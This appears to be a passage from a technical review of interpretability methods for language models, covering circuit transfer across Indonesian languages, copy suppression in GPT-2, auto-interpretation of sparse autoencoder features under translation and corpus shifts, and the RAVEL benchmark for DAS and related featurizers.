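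The researchers found the circuit on Indonesian texts and tested it on those texts and on texts in four local languages. In the table, "accuracy kept" is the share of the full model's accuracy that remains when only the selected heads are active, and "accuracy lost" is the share that is lost when the researchers ablate those heads. They compared the circuit with random sets of the same number of heads from outside it.

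| Language | Accuracy kept, circuit | Accuracy kept, random heads | Accuracy lost, circuit | Accuracy lost, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 81% | 43% | 53% | 14% |
| Acehnese | 88% | 61% | 38% | 18% |
| Buginese | 103% | 88% | 17% | 2% |
| Javanese | 83% | 57% | 43% | 21% |
| Minangkabau | 91% | 62% | 35% | 16% |

The circuit's scores can't be compared directly across languages because they don't subtract the accuracy the model would get by guessing. This inflates the scores more in the four local languages, where the model is less accurate, so the circuit appears to work better there than in Indonesian. The model classified 73.5% of Indonesian test texts correctly but only 39% of Buginese ones. With three possible labels, guessing gives about 33%, which is 45% of the Indonesian accuracy and 85% of the Buginese accuracy. The random heads kept close to these percentages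 of the model's accuracy, so the model was probably just guessing when only those heads were active.

Subtracting the guesses gives the circuit a rough corrected score of 65% in Indonesian and between 57% and 75% in Acehnese, Javanese and Minangkabau. The Buginese score is too unstable to interpret. By the same calculation, ablating the circuit reduced the model to roughly guessing in all five languages. This is good evidence that the heads found on Indonesian texts also matter for the translations. The calculation is approximate because the accuracies come from the test set and the intervention scores from a separate validation set.

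The results were weaker on XNLI, a harder task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Ablating the circuit still reduced performance more than ablating other heads, but the circuit alone preserved less of the model's performance. Nur'aini and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is spread more widely through the model.

They also used the circuit to decide which heads to train on the local languages. Training these heads worked, with an average accuracy of 54.4%, but training random heads outside the circuit worked almost as well, at 53.6%. Successful training is therefore little evidence that a set of heads carries out the task in the original model.

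The method identifies which heads matter, but not what they do. Without a matched partner, the deviation includes every way a text differs from the average. If complaints in the dataset often mention waiters, a head that detects waiters could score highly for sentiment. The method also needs a small set of possible answers, and the researchers searched for the circuit using only texts that the model had classified correctly.

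Ferrando and Voita's method doesn't need labels. Each activation inside the model is a sum of vectors from earlier parts, and they score each vector by how close it is to the total. They then trace the largest contributions back from any prediction. On 50 IOI prompts, this took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

Because the method doesn't compare each prompt with a contrasting one, it also finds components that the model uses for almost everything. In GPT-2 small, it recovered the known IOI heads and several others that were active on nearly every prompt. The extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both this method and patching, reports that this method tends to find larger circuits and more generic components.

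Generic components are still interesting, however. Ferrando and Voita applied their method to Llama 2 on 1,000 sentences from C4, a large web-text corpus. The pattern of contributions depended strongly on whether a token began a word or continued one. It also differed between types of function word, such as prepositions and articles, while the patterns for nouns, verbs and other content words overlapped much more. These results describe how information usually flows through the model, but they are not causal tests, because the method measures contributions without changing anything inside the model.

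### One head on a whole corpus

Researchers can also try to explain everything one component does, rather than find every component behind one task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) did this for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Mover heads in the IOI circuit. It was unclear why a model would learn a head that lowers the logit of the correct name.

They propose that the head corrects a tendency to repeat words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In an IOI sentence, the Name Mover heads predict "Mary", which has also already occurred, so head 10.7 lowers its score too, even though "Mary" is the right answer.

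The description from the templates was therefore correct but too narrow. The head lowers the score of the name it attends to, but it does the same for most words. This kind of error wouldn't show up as a drop in performance on new text. To find it, the researchers had to look beyond template sentences about one person passing another a drink.

#### Keeping only the hypothesised function

To test their explanation, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They ran the model on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. The head's output at each word is a sum of contributions from the earlier words it attends to, and the researchers restricted it in two ways:

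- They kept the contributions only from the 5% of earlier words that the model was already predicting most strongly as the next word, and replaced the rest with averages.
- From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the score of the word it came from.

In the example, the head can still use "love" to lower the score of "love", but it can't use "fair", and it can't use "love" to raise or lower the score of "hate". If the explanation is complete, these restrictions should make no difference to the model's predictions. The researchers measured how much the predictions changed, using the KL divergence, and compared this with the change from replacing the head's whole direct contribution to the output with an average:

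share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left) / (change with the head ablated)

If ablating the head changes predictions by 0.100 on average and the restricted version changes them by 0.023, copy suppression explains 77% of the effect. The actual share was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% for the 1% of predictions that the head affected most.

This test avoids several obstacles to patching. It needs no partner sentence because the replacement values are averages, no right answer because it compares whole sets of predictions, and no alignment because the explanation applies at every position. But researchers can run it only if they already have an explanation precise enough to determine which parts of the output to keep.

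#### How firm is 76.9%?

Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's reduction in the model's average error. But the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, so its effects on error partly cancel in the average. When McDougall and colleagues ignored the sign of each effect, the share fell to 45%. A description can therefore predict how useful a head is overall while missing much of what it does to individual predictions.

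The researchers also applied the same restrictions to other heads in the last three layers. None scored as high as head 10.7, but many scored above 50%, even though most of them presumably don't suppress copying. Some of head 10.7's 76.9% may therefore reflect how little the restrictions remove from any late head, so its score should be compared with the other heads' scores rather than with zero.

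In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated where the head attends using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier word. This preserved just 25% of the head's effect. The share rose to 61% after they included closely related words, such as plurals, and fitted two extra numbers for every word in the vocabulary. The researchers have not fully identified what else influences the head's attention.

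The head's weights provide separate support for the explanation. For 84.7% of the words in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, attending to the word makes the head suppress it more than nearly any other word. On real text, the same was true in 78% of cases where the head attended strongly to a word. Together, these results are good evidence that copy suppression is the head's main role on web text, but they don't explain when the head suppresses a word or by how much.

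### Comparing coverage

McDougall and colleagues measured *coverage*, or how much of what happens on a body of text an explanation accounts for. A score on selected sentences doesn't measure this, because a circuit can work perfectly on every agreement sentence in a corpus and still be irrelevant to almost all of the text.

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a looser measure of coverage. They used *attribution graphs*, which show how a model gets from a particular prompt to its next word. To make the graphs, they trained a substitute for the model's neurons, built from features that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features influenced each other on each prompt, and checked the results by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

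The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a substitute reproduces a smaller, 18-layer model. The largest version predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of a random sample of corpus prompts. To leave out trivial predictions, the sample included only prompts whose next token the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

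| Explanation | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression in head 10.7 (McDougall and colleagues) | Effect of the head on predictions, averaged over web text | 76.9% |
| Substitute model (Ameisen and colleagues) | Filtered corpus prompts with the same predicted token | 50% |
| Attribution graphs (Lindsey and colleagues) | Prompts tried that gave satisfying insight | About 25% |

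These numbers can't be compared directly. McDougall and colleagues use copy suppression to explain most of the effect of one head out of 144 in a small model, while Lindsey and colleagues attempt the far more ambitious task of explaining whole predictions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. Their figure of a quarter also depends on their own judgement and on which prompts they chose to try, so it is not an estimate for ordinary text. By their account, even a satisfying graph covers only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. For example, the graphs show what information moves between words but take the attention patterns as given.

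The 50% figure comes from a random sample, so it is more representative of a corpus, but it measures only how often the substitute predicts the same word as the original model, which it could do for different reasons. Attribution graphs also don't need the substitute's prediction to match, because they include correction terms for its errors on each prompt.

Researchers can also measure coverage for a single finding. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts the line that ends with it. They found features for these planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned using features that their method didn't capture.

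## Descriptions of features under paraphrase, translation and a change of corpus

To read an attribution graph, researchers need to know what each feature in it stands for. Features often come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. An SAE for a single layer can have 16,000 features or more, which is too many to describe by hand. Researchers therefore use *automatic interpretation*, which has four steps:

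1. Run a large corpus through the model and record where the feature is most active.
2. Show those excerpts to a language model, which writes a short description, such as "diseases and conditions".
3. Have a language model use the description to predict how active the feature will be on other excerpts.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

Feature descriptions, unlike most circuits, are already based on corpus text, so the test to add is controlled variation, such as restating the same content in other words or another language. Changing the corpus is also worth testing, given the 2021 warning that labels for BERT's neurons depended on the dataset.

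### What the scores measure

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four common scores:

- *Simulation* is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.
- *Detection* measures how well a language model can use the description to tell excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that don't.
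- *Fuzzing* does the same for marked words within an excerpt.
- *Purity* is high if the excerpts that activate the feature most are also the ones that clearly fit the description.

A high simulation score doesn't guarantee an accurate description. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". The score they examined used ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random ones will include it only about 0.5% of the time, so the mistake will almost never lower the score.

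Huang and colleagues checked 300 descriptions, each with a score of at least 0.8, that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the test words that fit its description, and the description covered only half of the words the neuron responded to. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

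### Three causes of failure

When a description that worked on one body of text fails on another, there are at least three possible causes.

- **Changed response.** The feature reacts differently to the same content in a new form. For example, it may respond to a sentence about an athlete in English but not in Serbian.
- **Narrow description.** The feature responds to more than the description covers, and the new text brings this out.
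- **Unstable score.** The feature and its description are the same as before, but the score moves because it depends on a few excerpts or on a language model's judgement.

Descriptions can also be too broad. In *FADE*, by Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". New sentences about trouser belts wouldn't activate it, and a tester could mistake this for a change in the feature's response.

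### One sentence in three languages and two scripts

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) keeps the content of each sentence fixed and looks for changes in how features respond. The study uses 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin script, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can change while everything else stays the same.

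Karne had Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrase the English sentences and translate the paraphrases. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest. Each sentence also has a control, an unrelated sentence in the same language and script that differs in length by at most three words. The four language-script variants and three versions of each sentence make 3,600 texts.

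Karne ran these texts through Google's Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each. The first analysis uses the Jaccard index, averaged over all layers, to measure how much the active features of two texts overlap. It does not use the feature descriptions.

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | Script | 0.73 |
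| English sentence and its English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language, and therefore wording | 0.50 |
| English sentence and its Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and an unrelated Russian sentence | All of these, and meaning | 0.13 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of meaning, because both compare English with Russian but only the first of the two compares texts with the same content. The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that many features respond to content and not only to its surface form. However, an overlap of 0.73 means that roughly one active feature in six changes when only the script changes.

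The second analysis tests individual descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, at the four layers where descriptions are available. For each sentence, Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and kept only those whose descriptions concern a topic or meaning. If such a feature responds to the topic or meaning in its description, it should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The *miss rate* is how often these features are inactive on those other versions.

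| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 10.1% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% | 22.2% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% | 26.1% |

Every selected feature is active on the English original by definition, so the share that stays active is one minus the miss rate. This share averages 0.90 for the English paraphrase and 0.74 for Serbian in Cyrillic. Rewording the Serbian sentences made little difference, with miss rates at layer 53 of 24.8% in Latin script and 33.6% in Cyrillic. The same features were inactive on the unrelated sentences 77–96% of the time, so most of them were not active on everything.

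The measured differences between languages are probably overestimates. Karne chose features because they were active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence. This gives other English and Russian versions an advantage, so the paper treats the differences as upper bounds.

The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither was used to choose the features. At layer 16 the miss rates are almost equal, but at layer 53 the rate for Cyrillic is 1.35 times the rate for Latin script. Karne suggests that the model was trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script. That fits the estimates of how common each script is online, but the study doesn't test it.

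A miss also doesn't show that the model no longer represents the content. Karne looked only at the last token, so a feature for athletes could have been active earlier, for instance at the word "skier". A more general feature could also have been active instead.

### What the missed sentences contained

Karne inspected 60 misses by hand to find out why features missed. The description at least partly fitted the feature's most activating excerpts in 92% of them. But the concept the description named was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences, and clearly present in 42%.

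A feature described as "mice" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about diabetic mice, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The feature's response changed even though the concept was still present. Another feature, described as "historical events", followed the same pattern on a sentence about a photographer who died in a medical centre. This description is too narrow because it leaves out whatever made the feature respond to the English and Russian versions.

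The two causes can occur together. Even where the description didn't fit the sentence, the feature responded to some versions and not others. The miss rates therefore measure changed responses, and the inspection estimates how often a narrow description was also involved. That estimate is rough, because one person judged the 60 cases and the 58% has a confidence interval of 46–70%.

An unstable score can't explain the misses, because Karne read the activations directly instead of asking a language model to predict them. Which model wrote the descriptions also mattered little. With descriptions from Gemini instead of Claude, the Cyrillic miss rate at layer 53 was 1.36 times the Latin one.

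### The same features in four corpora

Van der Ben and colleagues took a few hundred SAE features from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and interpreted each one separately on four corpora: the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), the web-text corpus C4, Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. For each corpus, Google's Gemini Flash described the feature from the ten excerpts that activated it most, then scored the description.

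Two features from Pythia-160M show how differently descriptions and scores can behave.

| Corpus | Feature 3070, description | Simulation score | Feature 7223, description | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Products, services or technical processes | 0.81 | Species of bacteria, often in infections | 0.87 |
| C4 | Promotional text about businesses and products | 0.74 | Diseases, viruses and bacteria | 0.88 |
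| Wikipedia | Disclosures, revelations or directives | 0.44 | Diseases and other medical conditions | 0.69 |
| Code | Comments in assembly language | 0.74 | Computer viruses | 0.79 |

The description of feature 3070 changes on Wikipedia, and the score drops by almost half. The description changes just as much on code, but the score stays at 0.74. The scores for feature 7223 are more stable, although its description changes from bacteria to computer viruses.

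Van der Ben and colleagues think feature 7223 may represent a broad idea of infection that covers both kinds of virus. If so, the description from the Pile was too narrow. But they scored each description only on the corpus it came from, so they did not test the description about bacteria on code. The stable score shows that each corpus yields a description that works there, which could also be true if the feature had two unrelated uses.

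### How much the scores move by themselves

The drop for feature 3070 could also be noise. To measure noise, the researchers kept the corpus fixed and interpreted each feature five times, each time with ten excerpts drawn at random from the 100 that activated it most. For feature 2208, all five descriptions were nearly identical and about algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, a range more than twice the drop for feature 3070. The comparison isn't exact, because the corpus experiment always used the top ten excerpts, which may give steadier scores.

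The researchers also changed the model that wrote the descriptions, reworded the descriptions, and compared three types of SAE. They then estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores for Pythia-160M.

| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| Random draw of excerpts | 50% | 20% | 11% | 63% |
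| Model that writes the description | 5% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| Rewording of the description | 4% | 8% | 29% | 7% |
| Type of SAE | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The corpus and the draw together account for 59–88% of the variation, depending on the score. The results for Apertus-8B are broadly similar, except that rewording accounts for 57% of the variation in fuzzing scores and the type of SAE accounts for 15% of the variation in detection scores. Researchers often use these scores to compare types of SAE, so two papers could easily disagree because they used different excerpts.

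The percentages are shares of the variation from these five sources only, and they depend on the conditions the researchers chose. The change of corpus would probably have accounted for a smaller share if the researchers had used four collections of web text instead of a set that includes computer code.

The share for random draws may also be specific to this experiment. The mean simulation score over all the Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If the excerpts had been sampled independently for each feature, chance differences should have nearly cancelled out over more than 200 features. The five draws also rank in the same order for Apertus-8B as for Pythia, which suggests that each draw had something in common across features, such as which places in the top 100 it used.

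The features' rankings also changed, which would not happen if the shift in average scores affected every feature equally. For simulation, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. Scores for individual features were therefore unreliable in this set-up, whatever caused the averages to shift.

This experiment can identify unstable scores, because the draws changed the score even when the description stayed almost the same. It can't show whether a feature responds differently in a new corpus or its description was too narrow, because the content and the description both change with the corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that noise must explain part of the corpus effect, since scores agreed poorly even between the Pile and C4, which they treat as similar web text. But the Pile also contains scientific papers and code,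 so some of that disagreement could come from real differences in content.

A better test would score all four descriptions of a feature on all four corpora, with several draws for each. If the Pile description of feature 3070 consistently failed on Wikipedia while the Wikipedia description worked there, the Pile description would be too narrow. Detecting a change in the feature's response would still require matched sentences like Karne's.

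### Predicting a response and finding an effect

A description can predict a feature's activation perfectly without explaining what the feature does to the model's output. The feature could carry information that later parts of the model don't use, or its effect could differ from what the description suggests.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found a feature that responds mainly to text about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model produced more language about war. Together, these results suggest that the feature promotes expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war", an effect that a description based only on the activating text would miss.

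To test whether descriptions matched a feature's effect on a model's output, researchers amplified the feature while the model continued a prompt such as "I think". A second language model then chose which of three sets of continuations matched the description. The other two sets came from amplifying random features. For one group of Gemma-2 features, descriptions based on activating text led to the right choice 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Descriptions based on the words the feature promotes did better, at 56.5%, although they were generally worse at predicting which text would activate a feature.

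Puri and colleagues also measured both sides. For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, their descriptions scored 0.78 out of 1 for picking out the natural text that activates a feature, but only 0.17 for its effect on the output. They call the second score faithfulness, but it is different from the faithfulness of a circuit:

effect = (highest share of continuations with the concept − share with the feature off) / (1 − share with the feature off)

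For example, if the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the feature off and at most 19% when researchers amplify it, the score is 0.17 / 0.98, or about 0.17. A feature with a low score may still have an effect, because the score doesn't count features that make a concept less likely.

Patching gives a more specific test. For a neuron said to represent years, Huang and colleagues propose running the model on "The year after 2023 is" while replacing the neuron's activation with its activation from a prompt about another year. If the model uses the neuron to determine the year in its answer, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested played such a role, even though the descriptions had high scores. The RAVEL benchmark also uses patching to score SAE features. Neither Karne nor van der Ben and colleagues intervened on a feature, so their results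 concern only when features respond.

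## RAVEL: scoring methods on unseen entities and unseen prompts

Researchers can start with an SAE feature and work out what it represents, or start with a concept, such as the continent a city is in, and search for the feature that represents it. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark to compare the many methods for this second kind of search. It scores each method on entities or prompts that were not used to find the feature.

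### Changing a city's continent and nothing else

In Llama2-7B, the model they studied, the activations at the word "Paris" form a vector of 4,096 numbers. The same numbers carry the city's continent, country, language and much else. A *featurizer* is a function that re-expresses this vector in other coordinates, ideally so that a few of them carry one attribute and no others. Those few coordinates are the feature, and patching can test them:

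1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the feature's value at "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and put the saved value in at "Paris". If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the feature carries the continent.
3. Do the same with "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the feature carries the language as well.

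The benchmark has five types of entity.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
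| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

Many of the templates are not sentences. Some are data records with the city filled in and the country left blank, and some give a solved example first.

RAVEL's tests on Llama2-7B use only the 2,800 entities and the templates on which the model was most accurate. Its average accuracy on these was 94–97%, depending on the type of entity. An "unseen" city is therefore new only to the interpretability method, and the scores don't cover places the model has learned little about.

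### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Huang and colleagues use two scores and their average:

Cause = share of patches that change the target attribute to the other entity's value

Iso = share of patches that leave a different attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

For example, the best method's feature for continents changed the continent of unseen cities in 69.2% of cases and left the other five attributes unchanged in 92.1% on average. Its Disentangle score is the average of the two, about 80.7.

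Patching the whole vector scores only about 40. It swaps every attribute at once, so Iso would be near zero and the average could barely exceed 50 even if the target always changed. In practice the target doesn't always change, probably because the patch covers one token in one layer and some information about Paris reaches the answer by other routes. The paper doesn't report Cause and Iso separately for this method, but another method that tends to replace much of the vector changed the target attribute of verbs in 79% of cases and preserved the other attributes in only 4%.

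A patch that does nothing also scores about 50, because its Iso score is nearly perfect and its Cause score is nearly zero. For example, *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an unsuccessful variant of its method that changed the target attribute of Nobel laureates in 2.0% of cases and preserved their other attributes in 98.8%, for a score of 50.4.

The useful part of the scale therefore starts at around 50. In a graded test, a feature that fell from 90 on familiar prompts to 50 on new ones would have lost all its value, but it would still have kept 0.56 of its score. Comparing Cause and Iso separately is safer.

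### Holding out entities or templates

RAVEL has two settings, and each randomly splits the data into 50% for training, 25% for choosing hyperparameters such as feature size, and 25% for the final test.

- In the **Entity** setting, the researchers divide the entities and use the same templates throughout. A method might learn from Paris and Tokyo and face Lima in the test.
- In the **Context** setting, they divide the templates and use the same entities throughout. The test might again be about Paris, but with a question in a form that the method has not seen.

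The tests on unseen entities and unseen prompts correspond to two levels of naturalness. The first puts new words in the same template, and the second uses a new template. No test combines them, so there is no score for a new city in a new template.

The Context setting may be easier than it sounds. Llama2-7B processes text from left to right, so the vector at "Paris" depends only on "Paris" and the text before it. The vector is therefore the same in "Paris is in the continent of" and "Paris is a city in the country of". A new template changes the vector only if it changes the text before the name. Otherwise, it changes only how the model later uses the vector.

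### How DAS learns a feature

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Yao and colleagues used to find the direction for grammatical number, represents a feature as a set of *k* directions at right angles to each other. If these are the rows of a matrix W, the patched vector is

h_new = h_base + Wᵀ(W h_source − W h_base)

where h_base is the vector for Paris and h_source the vector for Tokyo. The patch moves the Paris vector along the chosen directions until it matches the Tokyo vector there, and leaves it alone in every other direction.

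For example, if the chosen direction in a two-dimensional space is (0.6, 0.8), a base of (5, 0) and a source of (0, 5) have positions 3 and 4 along it. The patch moves the base by 1 along that direction, to (5.6, 0.8). This changes both coordinates, so a method that can only swap individual neurons would miss this feature.

DAS starts from random directions. For each training pair, it patches along the current directions, measures the probability the model assigns to the desired answer ("Asia"), and adjusts the directions to raise that probability. The model's weights never change. Huang and colleagues tried features of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions.

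Nothing in this training discourages a feature that changes the language too. The researchers therefore devised *multi-task DAS*, which also trains on pairs where the answer should stay the same:

loss = error on the target attribute + average error on the other attributes

A patch that turns "French" into "Japanese" now counts as an error when the target attribute is the continent. DAS needs correct answers only for the target attribute, while multi-task DAS needs them for every attribute.

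### Results on Llama2-7B

Llama2-7B dates from 2023, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still the most detailed results on the two settings. The Disentangle scores come from the paper's main table. The Cause and Iso scores are averages over the five entity types, calculated from the paper's appendix.

| Method | Entity: Cause | Entity: Iso | Entity: Disentangle | Context: Cause | Context: Iso | Context: Disentangle |
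|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | – | – | 40.5 | – | – | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 53.8 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 38.3 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 45.5 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 42.5 | 57.1 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 47.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
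| Multi-task DAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most. The masks select individual neurons and, like DAS, are trained on patching experiments. The researchers trained the SAE, which has 16,384 features, on activations from Wikipedia sentences that mention the training entities, then used a linear classifier to pick the features that best predicted each attribute.

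The SAE scores no better than a patch that does nothing, even though its features did have an effect. The feature for a city's country, for instance, changed the country of unseen cities in 70% of cases but preserved the other attributes in only 40%.

Multi-task DAS scores highest because of its Iso score. On unseen entities, it preserves the other attributes far more often than ordinary DAS, but it changes the target attribute less often, in only about a third of cases. Someone who wanted to edit a fact might well prefer ordinary DAS. The balance depends partly on the size chosen for each feature, since larger features generally raise Cause and lower Iso. The researchers picked the size with the best average.

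For both versions of DAS, Cause is almost 16 points higher with new templates than with new entities. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that new names were harder for the probe than new wordings. For cities, however, multi-task DAS changed the language in 51.7% of cases with new cities but in only 20.0% with new templates, a failure that the average over all attributes hides. Every other method also did worse on language with new templates, so those templates may have been unusually hard.

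### No score on familiar prompts

The table shows how well each method does after a shift, but not how much its score dropped, because Huang and colleagues don't report Cause or Iso scores for training entities in training templates, even in the appendices. The 60.1 for multi-task DAS could be a steep drop from, say, 95, or almost no change from 62. A steep drop would mean that the method had fitted its directions to the training entities, while almost no change would mean that Llama2-7B doesn't separate these attributes well for any entity.

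Comparing the two settings can't fill this gap, because the researchers trained a separate feature for each setting and used different test prompts. They also report only one run of each method, so it is unclear which of the smaller differences in the table are reliable.

The appendix includes a related comparison for linear probes, which involve no patching. With new templates, the probes were at least 99% accurate on every attribute. With new entities, accuracy was 96% for a city's continent but 18% for its latitude and 1% for a laureate's birth year.

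The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs has enough parameters to memorize a birth year for each of the 600 laureates the researchers kept. Testing on new templates doesn't reveal memorization, because the laureates are the same. A DAS feature can't memorize answers this way, since it only copies part of one vector into another, but its directions could still fit the training entities better than others.

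### Wikipedia on one side of the patch

Some of the patched values come from Wikipedia sentences that mention the second entity. For example, the value for Marie Curie might come from a sentence that says Poland declared 2011 the year of Marie Curie. If patching that value into a question about Einstein's field changes the answer from physics to chemistry, the model had encoded her field even though the sentence neither mentioned it nor needed it.

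However, RAVEL scores only the model's answers to queries, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the same feature when it continues an ordinary paragraph about Einstein. Amini and colleagues, by contrast, measured their effects on predictions within real sentences.

Mueller and colleagues offer a partial check of whether this source matters. They took half of their patched values from Wikipedia sentences and half from queries about a different attribute. In Gemma-2 2B, the scores for a city's country followed a similar pattern across layers with both sources but were generally lower with Wikipedia. The researchers consider Wikipedia the harder case because a patch is less likely to give the right answer by coincidence.

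### Newer models

That check was part of a 2025 rerun of RAVEL on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues used only cities and three attributes. Gemma answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and Llama 66.5%, and the researchers dropped the questions the models got wrong.

The answer should change in half of the test prompts and stay the same in the other half. The score is the percentage of correct outcomes, so doing nothing gives about 50 again. The table shows each method's best layer.

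| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask over principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Mask over SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

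DAS was again the best method. In this rerun it was trained to produce the answer each patch should give, whether or not that answer changes, so it resembles the earlier multi-task version. The test was also fairer to SAEs than the one in 2024. The SAEs came from large public collections, and the researchers chose features with a mask trained on patching experiments rather than with a classifier. But SAE features did no better overall than plain neurons, and on Llama they did worse for all three attributes.

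Every method scores highest on the continent. One reason may be that the data include only six continents, so two cities often share one and even a poor patch can leave the right answer in place.

The rerun confirms that DAS leads on newer models. It gives only one score per attribute, so it doesn't show whether new cities or new templates are harder for those models.

### RAVEL as a score for sparse autoencoders

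*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses RAVEL as one of eight tests for comparing SAEs. Its version covers three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate, trains a mask on 7,000 examples to choose the features, and tests the mask on 3,000 others. Multi-task DAS combined with masking, which the paper treats as a realistic upper limit, scored 0.87 out of 1.

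The test examples are described as separate from the training examples, but not as having new entities or templates, so a city could appear in both sets. The score still measures whether an SAE separates attributes, but it is weaker evidence of generalization than the original Entity and Context scores.

Developers of SAEs now use this version regularly. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a Cause score of 0.6 for a new kind of SAE, about twice the score of other SAEs with a similar number of active features. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) applies the test to models with some of their weights removed. In *C²R* (2026), a new training method reduces other faults in SAEs but leaves the RAVEL score about the same.

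*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that scored 0.717 overall, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation (the same measure as Iso). These scores are averages over five training runs. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.009, so a gap of 0.01 between two SAEs could easily be chance.

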